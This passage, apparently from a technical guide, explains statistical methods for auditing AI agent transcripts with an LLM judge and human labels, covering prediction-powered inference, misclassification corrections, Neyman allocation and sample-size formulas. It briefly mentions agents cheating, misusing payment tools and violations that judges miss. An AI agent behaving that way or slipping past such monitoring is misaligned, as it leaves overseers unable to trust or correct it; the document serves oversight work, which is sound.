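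The judge's flags add up to 4,000. In the audit of 500 flagged and 500 unflagged transcripts, reviewers find an average of 200 false alarms, each with a weight of 8, and 2.5 misses, each with a weight of 192. The false alarms subtract 1,600 and the misses add 480, so the total is 2,880.

The standard error remains 0.32 points because all the transcripts in a stratum have the same flag, so subtracting it does not reduce the variation within the stratum. The formula improves on simple weighting only if the judge's score separates violations from clean transcripts within strata. The unflagged group produces 92% of the variance, so a finer score would help most there. If such a score correlated at 0.5 with the labels in that group, the tuned version would lower the standard error to 0.28 points.

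Statisticians call this the augmented inverse-probability-weighted or doubly robust estimator, and van der Laan and van der Laan trace it to a 1994 paper by Robins and colleagues on missing data. "Doubly robust" refers to studies in which nobody set the inclusion probabilities and the analyst has to estimate them, for example because users' complaints determined which transcripts people reviewed. The result is then approximately right in large samples if either the estimated probabilities or the predicted labels are right. In a designed audit, the analyst knows the probabilities, so the result is approximately right in large samples even if the predicted labels are poor.

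### A method from the 1970s

Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Science* in 2023, and AI researchers have since produced many variants. Mozer, a statistician at Bentley University, argues that its core is about fifty years old. The PPI estimator of an average has the same formula as the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976. PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator from survey sampling, with λ as the regression coefficient. PPI was attractive because it promised valid inference however bad the predictor, which is the defining property of what survey statisticians call model-assisted estimation.

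Survey sampling and PPI differ in what they treat as random. Survey statisticians treat the population as fixed and only the sample drawn from it as random, while PPI treats the transcripts as a random sample from an infinite population. In the illustration this changes the standard error by about 1%, but it also changes the quantity being estimated. Labelling every transcript would reduce the error to zero for the rate in a fixed log, but an analyst who wants to know how the agents behave in general would still be uncertain, because the log is only one sample of their behaviour.

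Mozer also lists what PPI has added. It extends the correction beyond averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, makes the weight on the predictions an explicit choice and gives a formula for it, provides ready-made cross-fitting for predictors trained on the labels themselves, and comes with easy-to-use software. Survey sampling, in turn, offers PPI users post-stratification, checks for groups in which the predictions fail, and rules for deciding which units to label.

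The algebra is hard to dispute when the target is an average, such as a behaviour rate. It also lets an auditor rely on results about sampling designs that are decades older than language models.

### A test on 568 agent records

In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) tested these estimators on agent records scored by a real judge. They work at the consultancy Emerton Data and wrote GLIDE, an open-source Python library of PPI estimators and sampling methods. Their test used R-Judge, a public set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that covers general applications, programming, finance, the web and connected devices. Experts had labelled whether the agent's behaviour in each conversation posed a safety risk.

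The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received no examples and returned a verdict of safe or unsafe with a confidence score. It called 65.5% of the conversations unsafe, while the experts' rate was 52.5%. GLIDE's *Case Study* reports a correlation of 0.59 between verdicts and labels. The published figures imply that the judge caught 274 of 297 risky conversations and wrongly flagged 97 of 269 safe ones. The two groups total 566 conversations, presumably because the code drops those for which the judge gave no verdict.

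Martinon and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels, calculated intervals with five methods, and repeated this 1,000 times with new draws. "Stratified" in the table means they ran PPI++ within each of the five areas, with more labels where the judge's verdicts varied more (Neyman allocation). "Active" means they were more likely to draw conversations where the judge was less confident, and weighted the gaps to account for this.

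| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 0.137 | 143 |
| Active | 0.135 | 148 |
| Stratified | 0.131 | 157 |
| Judge alone | 0.066 | not valid |

The four methods that used human labels had roughly the right coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true rate) at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. Intervals based on the judge's scores alone were the narrowest, but they were centred 13 points too high, so they contained the true rate far less often than they should have.

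Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per stratum for this kind of interval, but their stratified method's coverage held up with only about 20. However, about half of the R-Judge conversations are risky, so even 20 labels include plenty of both risky and safe conversations. If only 3% of the transcripts were violations, a sample of 20 would contain few violations, if any.

The savings in labels are modest, partly because the pool is small. Using a judge that reads everything made 100 labels equivalent to 143, and the better sampling methods added at most 14 more. With the same correlation and a log so large that the judge's average has no sampling error, the formula *n*/(1 − ρ²) gives about 154 for PPI++. A small pool reduces the savings more when the judge is better. In a simulation of a related estimator with 500 labels, 1,000 further judged cases and a correlation of 0.9,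 the effective sample size was about 1,100, while the formula for a very large log gives 2,600.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Another group of methods starts from the judge's error rates. According to Evans, Guttman and colleagues, Bross showed in 1954 that correcting a misclassified proportion requires both the false-positive and the false-negative rate. In 1970, Tenenbein proposed estimating these rates by double sampling and derived the maximum likelihood estimate for this design, which is the rate that makes the observed counts most probable. For a log audit, this estimate is the same as the one from weighting by flag after the draw.

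The formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests is different. A judge with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* flags a share

*M* = *Se* × θ + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − θ)

of a log whose true violation rate is θ. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*M* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With the illustration's sensitivity of 83.3% and specificity of 98.35%, the formula returns (0.04 − 0.0165)/0.817 = 2.88%, as it should.

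In practice the analyst has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a collection of transcripts with human labels and judge scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for language-model judges and give its approximate variance. When the judge has read the whole log, this is

[(1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁]/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²,

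where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of clean transcripts and violations in the calibration set.

When violations are rare, the term for clean transcripts dominates. Suppose the analyst knows the sensitivity exactly and estimates the specificity from 200 clean transcripts. The judge will wrongly flag about three of them. If it flags exactly three, the estimated violation rate is 3.1%. With four it is 2.5%, and with eight it is zero. Error in the specificity estimate alone gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, on a rate of 2.88%.

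The Rogan-Gladen formula remains imprecise even with a larger calibration set. If the analyst estimates the judge's error rates from all 1,000 transcripts of the plain random audit, the standard error is 0.54 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The formula uses the labels only to estimate those error rates, and discards their direct evidence about the violation rate. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the formula is never more precise than even the plain difference estimator, and matches its precision only if the judge is perfect. For the R-Judge verdicts, the variance formula gives an effective sample size of about 54 from 100 labels.

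Lee and colleagues work out when their correction outperforms human labels alone. At a violation rate of 2.88%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 97.4% on both. The correction does best for rates near 50%.

Even there, it can do badly with a weak judge. Chen and colleagues used two language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They had between 414 and 494 comparisons and used human labels for 10% of them. The 90% intervals from the Rogan-Gladen formula were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The ordinary formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human labels alone, would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using these judges did not reduce the number of labels needed.

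In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, the job site Indeed applied the correction to its own data. A model classified about 4,000 records, and people checked about 100 of them. The correction raised the estimated share from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If those 100 records were a random sample, their labels alone would have given an interval about half as wide.

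In return, the Rogan-Gladen formula offers some protection when the labels come from a different log. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the violation rate has changed, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. Suppose the analyst has labels only from an older log in which 10% of transcripts were violations, and the judge's error rates are the same in both logs. The formula still gives 2.88% for the new log. The difference estimator gives 4.2% and weighting by flag gives 5.2%, because both use quantities from the old log that depend on its violation rate.

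This protection fails when the error rates differ. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% in the calibration set, perhaps because the clean transcripts there are short and simple, the estimate for the illustration's log is 3.6%. A false-alarm rate of 3% would give an estimate of 1.2%. More labels from the same set would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. A random audit of the log in question needs neither assumption, so the Rogan-Gladen formula is best used only when nobody can label that log.

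In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make such methods more stable. They estimate the judge's error rates and the failure rate together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range derived from the same human labels. They report up to 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels are few. The restriction introduces some bias, which may be acceptable when choosing between prototypes but is harder to defend in an audit that has to convince sceptics.

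### Comparing two agents

Analysts often want to compare agents, and it is tempting to save labels by correcting the judge's results for all of them with one pooled sample. Mozer shows that this biases the comparison whenever the judge's average error differs between the groups. Suppose two agents in the illustration produced 50,000 transcripts each, and both broke the rule in 2.88% of them:

| | Judge's rate | True average gap | After pooled correction | After separate correction |
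|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5.0% | −2.12 points | 3.88% | 2.88% |
| Agent B | 3.0% | −0.12 points | 1.88% | 2.88% |

The pooled gap of −1.12 points is correct for the log as a whole but wrong for both agents. Agent A appears to break the rule twice as often as agent B. The correction cancels out when the analyst compares the agents, which leaves the judge's original difference of two points, and more labels won't reduce it. The judge's error could plausibly differ between agents if one explains its actions at length and this makes the judge more likely to flag them, or if the provider updates the judge model between the two evaluations.

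Correcting each agent's estimate with that agent's own labels removes the bias but makes the comparison less precise. With 500 labels per agent and the plain difference estimator, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.9 points.

Sharing a sensitivity and specificity between agents can cause larger errors, because the formula divides any mismatch by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is small for a weak judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges' scores placed it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened those gaps to 22 and 33 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both judges had graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's.

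Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 14 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler therefore advises checking the judge's error rates for each model before applying the same correction across models, which requires human labels for every model.

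## Choosing which transcripts to audit

The two-phase audit in the illustration split 1,000 labels evenly between flagged and unflagged transcripts, which gave a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. The even split was arbitrary, and a better split of the same 1,000 labels lowers the standard error to 0.28 points.

### What makes a good stratum

A stratum is a group of transcripts with its own sampling rate. Stratifying helps when transcripts in the same stratum are alike in the behaviour under study and the strata differ from one another. Perfect strata would separate all transcripts with violations from all clean ones. Building them would require labelling the whole log, but strata based on any feature that predicts violations still help.

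The judge's flag is the obvious feature to use first when choosing transcripts, and other features can help find violations that the judge misses. An agent can misuse a payment tool only in runs where it had one, so the tools used and the type of task often matter. Cheating tends to show up in successful runs and refusals in failed ones. In a long run, the agent has more chances to break a rule and the judge has more text in which to miss the violation. Dubois and colleagues advise spreading a validation set over outcomes and the judge's categories and confidence levels, and including transcripts in which the judge detected nothing.

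The analyst has to know the stratum of every transcript in the log, because the weights depend on the size of each stratum. A script can usually extract tools, length and outcome from the metadata. But an analyst can easily create too many strata. Four features with three levels each make 81 strata, so a budget of 1,000 labels allows only about 12 per stratum. Estimating the spread within a stratum requires at least two labels.

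The analyst must also define the strata before seeing any labels. Suppose reviewers find three violations among 500 unflagged transcripts, and the analyst notices that all three are long runs involving a refund. If the analyst then makes long refund runs a separate stratum, every sampled transcript in it may be a violation, while the other unflagged transcripts in the sample contain none. Because the labels don't vary within either group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the unflagged transcripts, which cause most of the uncertainty. Long refund runs are a good stratum for the next audit, but this audit has to keep its original strata.

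### Proportional and Neyman allocation

Let *Wₕ* be the share of the log in stratum *h*, *nₕ* the number of labels there, and *Sₕ* the standard deviation of the labels. For a yes/no behaviour with rate *pₕ*, *Sₕ* is √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)). Ignoring the small correction for sampling from a finite log, the variance of the estimate is

Σ *Wₕ*² *Sₕ*² / *nₕ*.

Under proportional allocation, every stratum has the same sampling rate, so *nₕ* = *n* *Wₕ* and the variance becomes Σ *Wₕ* *Sₕ*² / *n*, which includes only the variation within strata. The variance from a plain random sample also includes variation between strata, because the share of flagged transcripts in the sample varies by chance. In the illustration, the variance of the labels is 0.0280, of which 0.0144 lies within the two groups and 0.0136 between them. Fixing the sample at 40 flagged and 960 unflagged transcripts therefore cuts the variance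 almost in half and gives a standard error of 0.38 points. Weighting a plain random sample by flag after the draw gives the same precision.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that unequal rates can do better. One more label in stratum *h* lowers the variance by about *Wₕ*² *Sₕ*² / *nₕ*². If this figure is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label to the first improves the estimate. With 40 flagged and 960 unflagged labels, an extra flagged label is worth 48 times as much as an extra unflagged one. With 500 of each, an extra unflagged label is worth 12 times as much as an extra flagged one. The best split lies where the figures are equal, which happens when

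*nₕ* = *n* × *Wₕ* *Sₕ* / Σ *Wₖ* *Sₖ*.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For the flagged group, *Wₕ* *Sₕ* is 0.04 × 0.490 = 0.0196, and for the unflagged group it is 0.96 × 0.0705 = 0.0677. About 22% of the 1,000 labels, or 225, should go to flagged transcripts and the other 775 to unflagged ones. The standard error is (0.0196 + 0.0677)/√1,000 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points.

| Design | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Violations found, on average | Standard error (points) | Plain random labels needed for the same precision |
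|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | about 40 | about 960 | 29 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| Proportional | 40 | 960 | 29 | 0.38 | 1,950 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 303 | 0.32 | 2,800 |
| Neyman | 225 | 775 | 139 | 0.28 | 3,700 |

More than three-quarters of the labels go to transcripts the judge did not flag, and reviewers will find about four violations among them. A flagged transcript is seven times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one, but there are 24 times as many unflagged transcripts. Flagged transcripts would get most of the labels only if the judge had missed fewer than about 40 violations in the whole log, but it missed 480.

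Neyman discussed the same temptation for a survey of Polish workers, and advised against always leaving out a stratum with a low share of workers. If workers make up 60% of one stratum and 5% of another, it would be unreasonable to sample both at the same rate, but the second could contain as many workers in total, and their families could live quite differently. Likewise, the violations a judge misses may differ in kind from those it catches.

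Stratifying on a second feature can reduce the standard error considerably. Suppose 9,600 of the unflagged runs in the illustration used a payment tool, and these contain 400 of the 480 missed violations. With those runs as a third stratum, Neyman allocation assigns about 300 labels to flagged transcripts, 295 to unflagged payment runs and 405 to the rest. The standard error falls to 0.21 points. Simple random sampling would need about 6,600 labels to match that.

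Reading time, and therefore the cost of a label, can also differ between strata. Applying the same argument to each extra dollar instead of each extra label makes the allocation proportional to *Wₕ* *Sₕ* divided by the square root of the cost per label. If long runs take reviewers four times as long to read as short ones, their sampling rate should be half as high, other things being equal.

### When the analyst guesses wrong

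Neyman allocation depends on violation rates that the analyst does not know yet. Small errors hardly matter. Anywhere between 150 and 330 flagged labels, the standard error in the illustration still rounds to 0.28 points. Large errors matter mainly in one direction:

| Assumed violation rate among unflagged transcripts | Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Actual standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
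| 2% | 127 | 873 | 0.29 |
| 0.5% (correct) | 225 | 775 | 0.28 |
| 0.01% | 671 | 329 | 0.38 |
| 0.001% | 866 | 134 | 0.59 |

When in doubt, it is safer to assume that the judge misses a lot. Overestimating how much it misses by a factor of four barely worsens the estimate, but trusting the judge too much can make the estimate worse than one from a plain random sample.

An allocation that suits one question can be wrong for another. Neyman describes how the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to select about 15% of the records of the 1921 Italian census for preservation before the originals were destroyed. They could not know which characteristics later researchers would study. Neyman wrote that the best approach in such a case is to sample in proportion to the size of the strata, because a wrong adjustment can increase the variance. In the illustration, suppose the analyst later wants to know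 how often agents gave up early, and the true rate is 10% among both flagged and unflagged transcripts. The standard error would be 0.95 points with proportional allocation, 1.04 with the Neyman allocation for rule violations, and 1.29 with the even split. The Neyman allocation increases the error only slightly, but the even split increases it more, so an audit that has to answer several questions should keep its sampling rates fairly close together.

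### How much stratifying saved for search-engine judgments

In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues measured how much human grading stratified sampling saves, using data that people had already labelled. Language models had graded how relevant documents were to search queries, and the researchers estimated the average difference between the models' grades and those of human assessors. They used three public test collections and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B. They defined the strata in advance, drew query-document pairs from each stratum in proportion to its size, and stopped when the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.05 grade points to either side of the estimate. They repeated each simulation ten times.

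The researchers also compared possible stratifiers by how well each predicted whether a model's grade was wrong. The grade was the best single predictor, ahead of the model's probability for that grade and several related measures of confidence. This held for all three models and collections, which gives analysts some reason to stratify by grade when they have no labels.

With one stratum per grade, the procedure needed between 22% and 76% fewer human labels than simple random sampling. For Llama on the Robust 2004 collection, the number fell from 1,045 to 246. Adding the model's probability for its grade reduced the labels needed by up to 86%, with Qwen needing 115 instead of 824. But the 86% comes from the best of several numbers of strata, which an analyst could not know beforehand. Using more strata sometimes required more labels. For Qwen on another collection, the number rose from 818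 with five strata to 879 with seven.

Stratifying increased the number of labels Merlo and colleagues needed to estimate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. For Mistral on Robust 2004, kappa took 1,298 labels with simple random sampling, 1,782 with three strata and 3,025 with two. They attribute this to lopsided strata, one of which contained over 85% of the pairs, combined with a kappa estimator that needs many labels from every stratum. An agent log with 96% of its transcripts unflagged is even more lopsided. The imbalance does no harm when estimating a rate, but an analyst who also wants to report kappa should check the design separately for that purpose.

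Because the draws were proportional, weighting a simple random sample after drawing it would also have achieved most of these savings. Neyman allocation could have saved more.

### Sampling by the judge's uncertainty

If the judge reports its confidence, auditors can set a separate inclusion probability for each transcript. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes drawing a transcript more often when the judge is less certain about it, then using the difference estimator for unequal probabilities. Because each transcript gets its own random draw, the number of labels varies a little around the budget.

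The best probability of auditing a transcript is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between the label and the judge's score. This is Neyman's rule with each transcript as its own stratum. For a yes/no verdict, it is the square root of the chance that the verdict is wrong, so a verdict with a 25% chance of error should be audited five times as often as one with a 1% chance. For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès in practice use the estimated chance of error itself, which makes the ratio 25 to one and samples confident verdicts less often than the ideal rule would. In their tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, their method needed over 80% fewer labels in the best case than random sampling without a model.

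The danger is a judge that is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge in the illustration assigns a near-zero probability of violation to 100 of the 480 violations it missed, and the rule gives each of them an inclusion probability of 1 in 10,000. In 99% of audits, reviewers will see none of them. In the other 1%, they will usually see just one, which has a weight of 10,000 and adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but these 100 transcripts alone contribute a standard error of one point, nearly twice that of a plain random sample of 1,000. The standard error calculated from most samples would miss this contribution, because none of the 100 transcripts would be in the sample.

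Zrnic and Candès limit the weights by mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with a uniform rate. With an equal mix, every transcript has at least half the chance it would have in a plain random sample. In the illustration this minimum is 0.5%, so no weight can exceed 200, and the 100 hidden violations contribute only 0.14 points to the standard error. Every transcript also keeps at least half its uncertainty-based probability, so the variance due to sampling is at most about double that of the better of the two rules. Neyman allocation with two strata already has a minimum, because the analyst draws unflagged transcripts at a rate of 0.8%, and no label has a weight above 124.

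Overconfidence is common enough to matter in practice. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) tested the method on three text-annotation tasks, including estimates of the share of right-leaning news articles and of headlines containing misinformation. GPT-4o annotated the texts and stated its confidence. Sampling in proportion to its stated doubt often produced wide intervals. In a survey about approval of a presidential candidate, uncertainty-based sampling that relied on a model trained on little data was less precise than uniform sampling with the same number of labels.

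To address this, Li and colleagues mix the uncertainty-based sampling rates with a uniform rate. They label a first batch, use it to estimate where the model makes errors, allow for that estimate being wrong, and pick the mix with the smallest worst-case variance. Over 500 repeated draws per setting, the mix was essentially never less precise than either method alone and sometimes much more precise than both. However, the analyst must decide how much error to allow for in the estimate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice can put the rates too close to uniform or too far from it. With only a few hundred labels, a fixed minimum sampling rate is easier to defend because it requires no estimate of the judge's errors. More elaborate methods may also add little. On the R-Judge conversations, sampling by confidence improved precision only as much as adding about five labels per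 100 to a uniform sample with the same judge.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

The image-sharing company Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling on a far larger scale. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. It estimates what share of all views went to content that violated a given policy. In its basic form, the sampling weight of an item is

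views × (risk score + ε),

where the risk score comes from the company's safety models and ε is a small positive number that keeps every viewed item in the draw. Items without a score, such as new posts, receive the day's median score so that they are not left out. The estimator then corrects for the unequal sampling probabilities.

Across three policy areas, adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Reading these factors as savings in labels would overstate the gain in precision. In the illustration, the even split raises the share of violations in the sample about tenfold and Neyman allocation raises it less than fivefold, yet Neyman allocation is more precise. Dobi and colleagues also report narrower intervals in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations. They set ε to one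 millionth, which keeps all the probabilities above zero but does little to limit the weights.

The system labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day per policy area. The researchers calculate that this is enough to detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% between two weekly averages, assuming that errors on different days are independent. The system also stores each sampled item's views by country, age of the content and the part of the site where people saw it, so a single sample provides estimates for each of these categories. An agent operator could break down estimates by customer, tool or model version in the same way, although estimates for small groups would be imprecise.

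A less accurate safety model, like a worse judge, widens the intervals but does not bias the estimate. When Pinterest updates the model, it runs the measurement once with the old scores and once with the new, and checks that the results agree within their statistical uncertainty. The same test is useful for agent audits because a disagreement would point to an error in the sampling code or the weights.

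Pinterest uses a language model to label content, and people check a random subsample and a reference set. The sampling weights correct for how the system selected items but not for labelling errors. The researchers considered the Rogan-Gladen correction but decided to monitor the model's error rates instead. In many policy areas, they found that inconsistent labelling and changes in the mix of content caused more day-to-day variation than sampling did. An operator in that position would gain more from improving the labels than from refining the strata.

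### Drawing in waves

An analyst who doesn't know how often the judge misses violations can label some transcripts first and use the results to set the sampling rates for the rest. This creates a statistical problem, because the chance of drawing a later transcript depends on the earlier labels. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) shows how to keep the estimate valid.

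The first wave is a uniform random sample. Before each later wave, the analyst uses all the labels so far to set new selection probabilities for the whole log. Reviewers skip any transcript they have already labelled. A transcript's weight is one divided by the probability that it was passed over in every earlier wave and drawn in the current one. Suppose the first wave draws each transcript with probability 0.25%, and the second draws flagged ones with probability 5%. A flagged transcript drawn in the second wave then has a weight of 1/(0.9975 × 0.05) ≈ 20.05.

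The proof works one wave at a time. Each wave's probabilities depend only on labels the analyst already has, so they are fixed before the new draw. The weighted total from that wave is therefore unbiased for the whole log, by the same argument as for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The factor for not being drawn in earlier waves accounts for the transcripts that reviewers have already labelled. An average of these estimates is also unbiased if the analyst decides in advance how much each wave counts, for example in proportion to its expected size. If the analyst later changes these shares to favour the wave with the preferred result, the average is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

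In the illustration, a first wave of 250 labels would contain about 10 flagged and 240 unflagged transcripts. In 30% of such samples, reviewers would find no violations among the 240. An analyst who took this literally would put the miss rate at zero and assign no further labels to unflagged transcripts. Kluger and Bates rule this out by requiring every transcript's probability of being labelled to stay at least a fixed distance from zero and one in every wave. As a simple further precaution, analysts can add one imaginary violation and one imaginary clean transcript before calculating the rate. This turns 0 out of 240 into 1 out of 242, or 0.4%, which happens to be close to the true 0.5%.

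Learning the rates uses some of the labels. If the first wave led to exactly the right allocation for the remaining 750 labels, and the analyst weighted by flag within each wave, the overall standard error would be about 0.31 points. That is worse than the 0.28 an analyst would get by knowing the rates from the start, and hardly better than the even split. With only two strata, a cautious guess at the miss rate works as well as sampling in waves. Waves are more useful when there are many strata or when the analyst has no basis for a guess.

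Kluger and Bates tested their method in five simulations, based on synthetic data, house prices, proteins and tree cover, with 1,000 to 5,000 labels each. The first wave used a quarter to a third of the budget. Drawing in waves increased the effective sample size by a factor of up to about 1.8 compared with uniform sampling. Going from two waves to six sometimes helped a little, and going to 26 had no visible benefit. The 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time, though slightly less often in one experiment. All five simulations estimated regression coefficients or a quantile, so they provide little evidence about how well the intervals perform for a behaviour that occurs in 3% of transcripts.

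### Estimating a rate and searching for bad cases

Reviewers can find the worst transcripts much faster by using keyword searches, the judge's highest scores and their own hunches than by drawing at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking, for example, at tasks on which an agent's scores varied widely between attempts, or at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Choosing transcripts because they look typical is no safer for estimating a rate than choosing them because they look suspicious. Gini and Galvani sampled the Italian census in a similar way, picking 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of certain known characteristics matched the national ones. Neyman showed that estimates from such a sample are generally unbiased only if those characteristics have a straight-line relationship with whatever the researcher wants to measure. When he plotted average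 income against the birth rate, one of the characteristics Gini and Galvani had used, the relationship was far from a straight line.

One audit can estimate the violation rate and review every suspicious transcript for the safety team if the analyst searches for those transcripts before drawing the sample. The analyst puts them in their own stratum with an inclusion probability of one, so reviewers read all of them and each has a weight of one in the estimate. Suppose a search of the illustration's log finds 100 suspicious transcripts, all of them flagged, and 90 turn out to be violations. Reviewers label all 100, and the analyst divides the other 900 labels between the remaining flagged transcripts and the unflagged ones by Neyman allocation. The standard error rises only from 0.28 to 0.29 points.

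If the analyst instead added these 100 hand-picked transcripts to the ordinary flagged sample, the estimated violation rate would rise from 2.9% to about 3.2%. If the analyst finds a suspicious transcript after the draw, they can still raise the sampling rate for similar transcripts in the next wave.

The random part of the audit also helps the search. In the Neyman design, reviewers find about four violations that the judge missed, and these may reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. The analyst can then rewrite the judge's instructions to catch it and search the whole log with the new judge for more cases. The current estimate should still use the old judge's strata, because the analyst chose the new instructions after seeing the labels.

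## How many transcripts to grade

The audits so far started from a budget of 1,000 labels. An analyst can also start from the precision they need and work back to a number of labels. For a plain random sample without a judge, rearranging the formula for the standard error (SE) gives

*L* = *p*(1 − *p*)/SE²,

where *L* is the number of labels and *p* the violation rate. Suppose the analyst in the illustration wants a 95% interval that extends half a percentage point to either side of the estimate. The standard error then has to be 0.25 points, which takes 0.02797/0.0025² ≈ 4,475 labels and costs $44,750.

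The formula requires a guess at the rate that the audit is supposed to measure. The judge's estimate of 4% is good enough for this and gives about 6,100 labels. Assuming 50% is always safe but would require 40,000.

Testing a claimed rate takes more labels than estimating one. If an operator states a violation rate that is wrong by half a percentage point, an interval of this width will exclude the stated rate only about half the time. Detecting the error 80% of the time requires a standard error of 0.5/2.8 ≈ 0.18 points, and therefore about twice as many labels, by the standard formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026).

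### How many labels a judge saves

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for audits in which a judge reads *N* transcripts and people label a random *n* of them. It simplifies to

1/*L* = (1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. The first term comes from the variation in the labels that the judge cannot predict, and only more labels reduce it. The second comes from the variation it can predict, and more judge calls reduce that.

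Kim's main example aims for the precision of 200 human labels, with a squared correlation of 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 items, 65 human labels are enough. An investigator with 100 labels needs only 400 scores, though the formula gives about 93 labels for that many scores. The number of labels needed cannot fall below *L*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge scores.

Extra judge calls help most when the judge is good. If the estimate must be as precise as one from 100 labels alone, doubling the number of judge scores from 200 to 400 lowers the labels needed from 33 to 25 when the squared correlation between scores and labels is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when it is 0.1. In simulations by Chen, Guo and Li, the gains levelled off at around 10 to 20 predictions per label.

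Even an excellent predictor can save far fewer labels if it has too few items to score. Chen, Guo and Li planned a comparison of cell types that would have needed 785 labels without predictions. With a predictor whose squared correlation was 0.97, they still needed 325 labels, because there were only 500 further cells for it to score. With an unlimited supply of cells, 24 labels would have been enough.

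If the judge reads the whole log and the question is only about that log, the second term disappears. With a squared correlation of 0.49, the analyst in the illustration then needs about 2,300 labels instead of 4,475.

For a yes/no judge, the squared correlation follows from the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the violation rate and the share *M* of transcripts it flags:

ρ² = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² × *p*(1 − *p*)/[*M*(1 − *M*)].

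When both violations and flags are rare, this is close to the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. In the illustration, that product is 0.83 × 0.60 = 0.50.

The same judge saves less grading when the behaviour is rarer. If violations in the illustration were ten times rarer and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 13% of its flags would be correct and the squared correlation would fall to 0.10. Chen, Guo and Li found an even smaller saving in labels with skin images, 1.8% of which showed a melanoma. Their best model ranked a melanoma above a harmless lesion 83% of the time, but using 10,000 of its predictions reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

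### What stratifying adds

Kim also considers varying the sampling rate with the judge's reliability. With a squared correlation of 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, this saves at most 12.9% of the labels compared with a uniform rate. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2%.

Poorly chosen sampling rates can increase the number of labels needed by far more than well-chosen rates reduce it. In another of Kim's examples, with two equal strata and squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design needs 94 labels, a uniform rate needs about 101, and a design that samples the more predictable stratum too heavily needs 195.

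Stratifying by flag saves much more in the illustration. Neyman allocation lowers the labels needed from 2,300 to about 1,220, or by 47%. The difference arises because Kim's formula assumes that the human ratings vary equally in both strata, so that only the judge's reliability differs. For large pools, the share of labels saved is

1 − (Σ *Wₕ* *Sₕ*)² / Σ *Wₕ* *Sₕ*²,

where *Sₕ* is now the standard deviation of whatever the judge leaves unexplained in stratum *h*. In Kim's most favourable case, one standard deviation is about twice the other. In the illustration, the standard deviation among flagged transcripts is seven times that among unflagged ones.

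### When the judge pays for itself

A judge can save labels and still waste money. Let *R* be the cost of a label divided by the cost of a judge call, and let *s* = √(1 − ρ²). For a large log and a random audit, the cheapest mix has

*N*/*n* = (ρ/*s*) × √*R*

judge calls per label. Putting this into Kim's formula gives the cost of the audit as a fraction of what labels alone would cost for the same precision:

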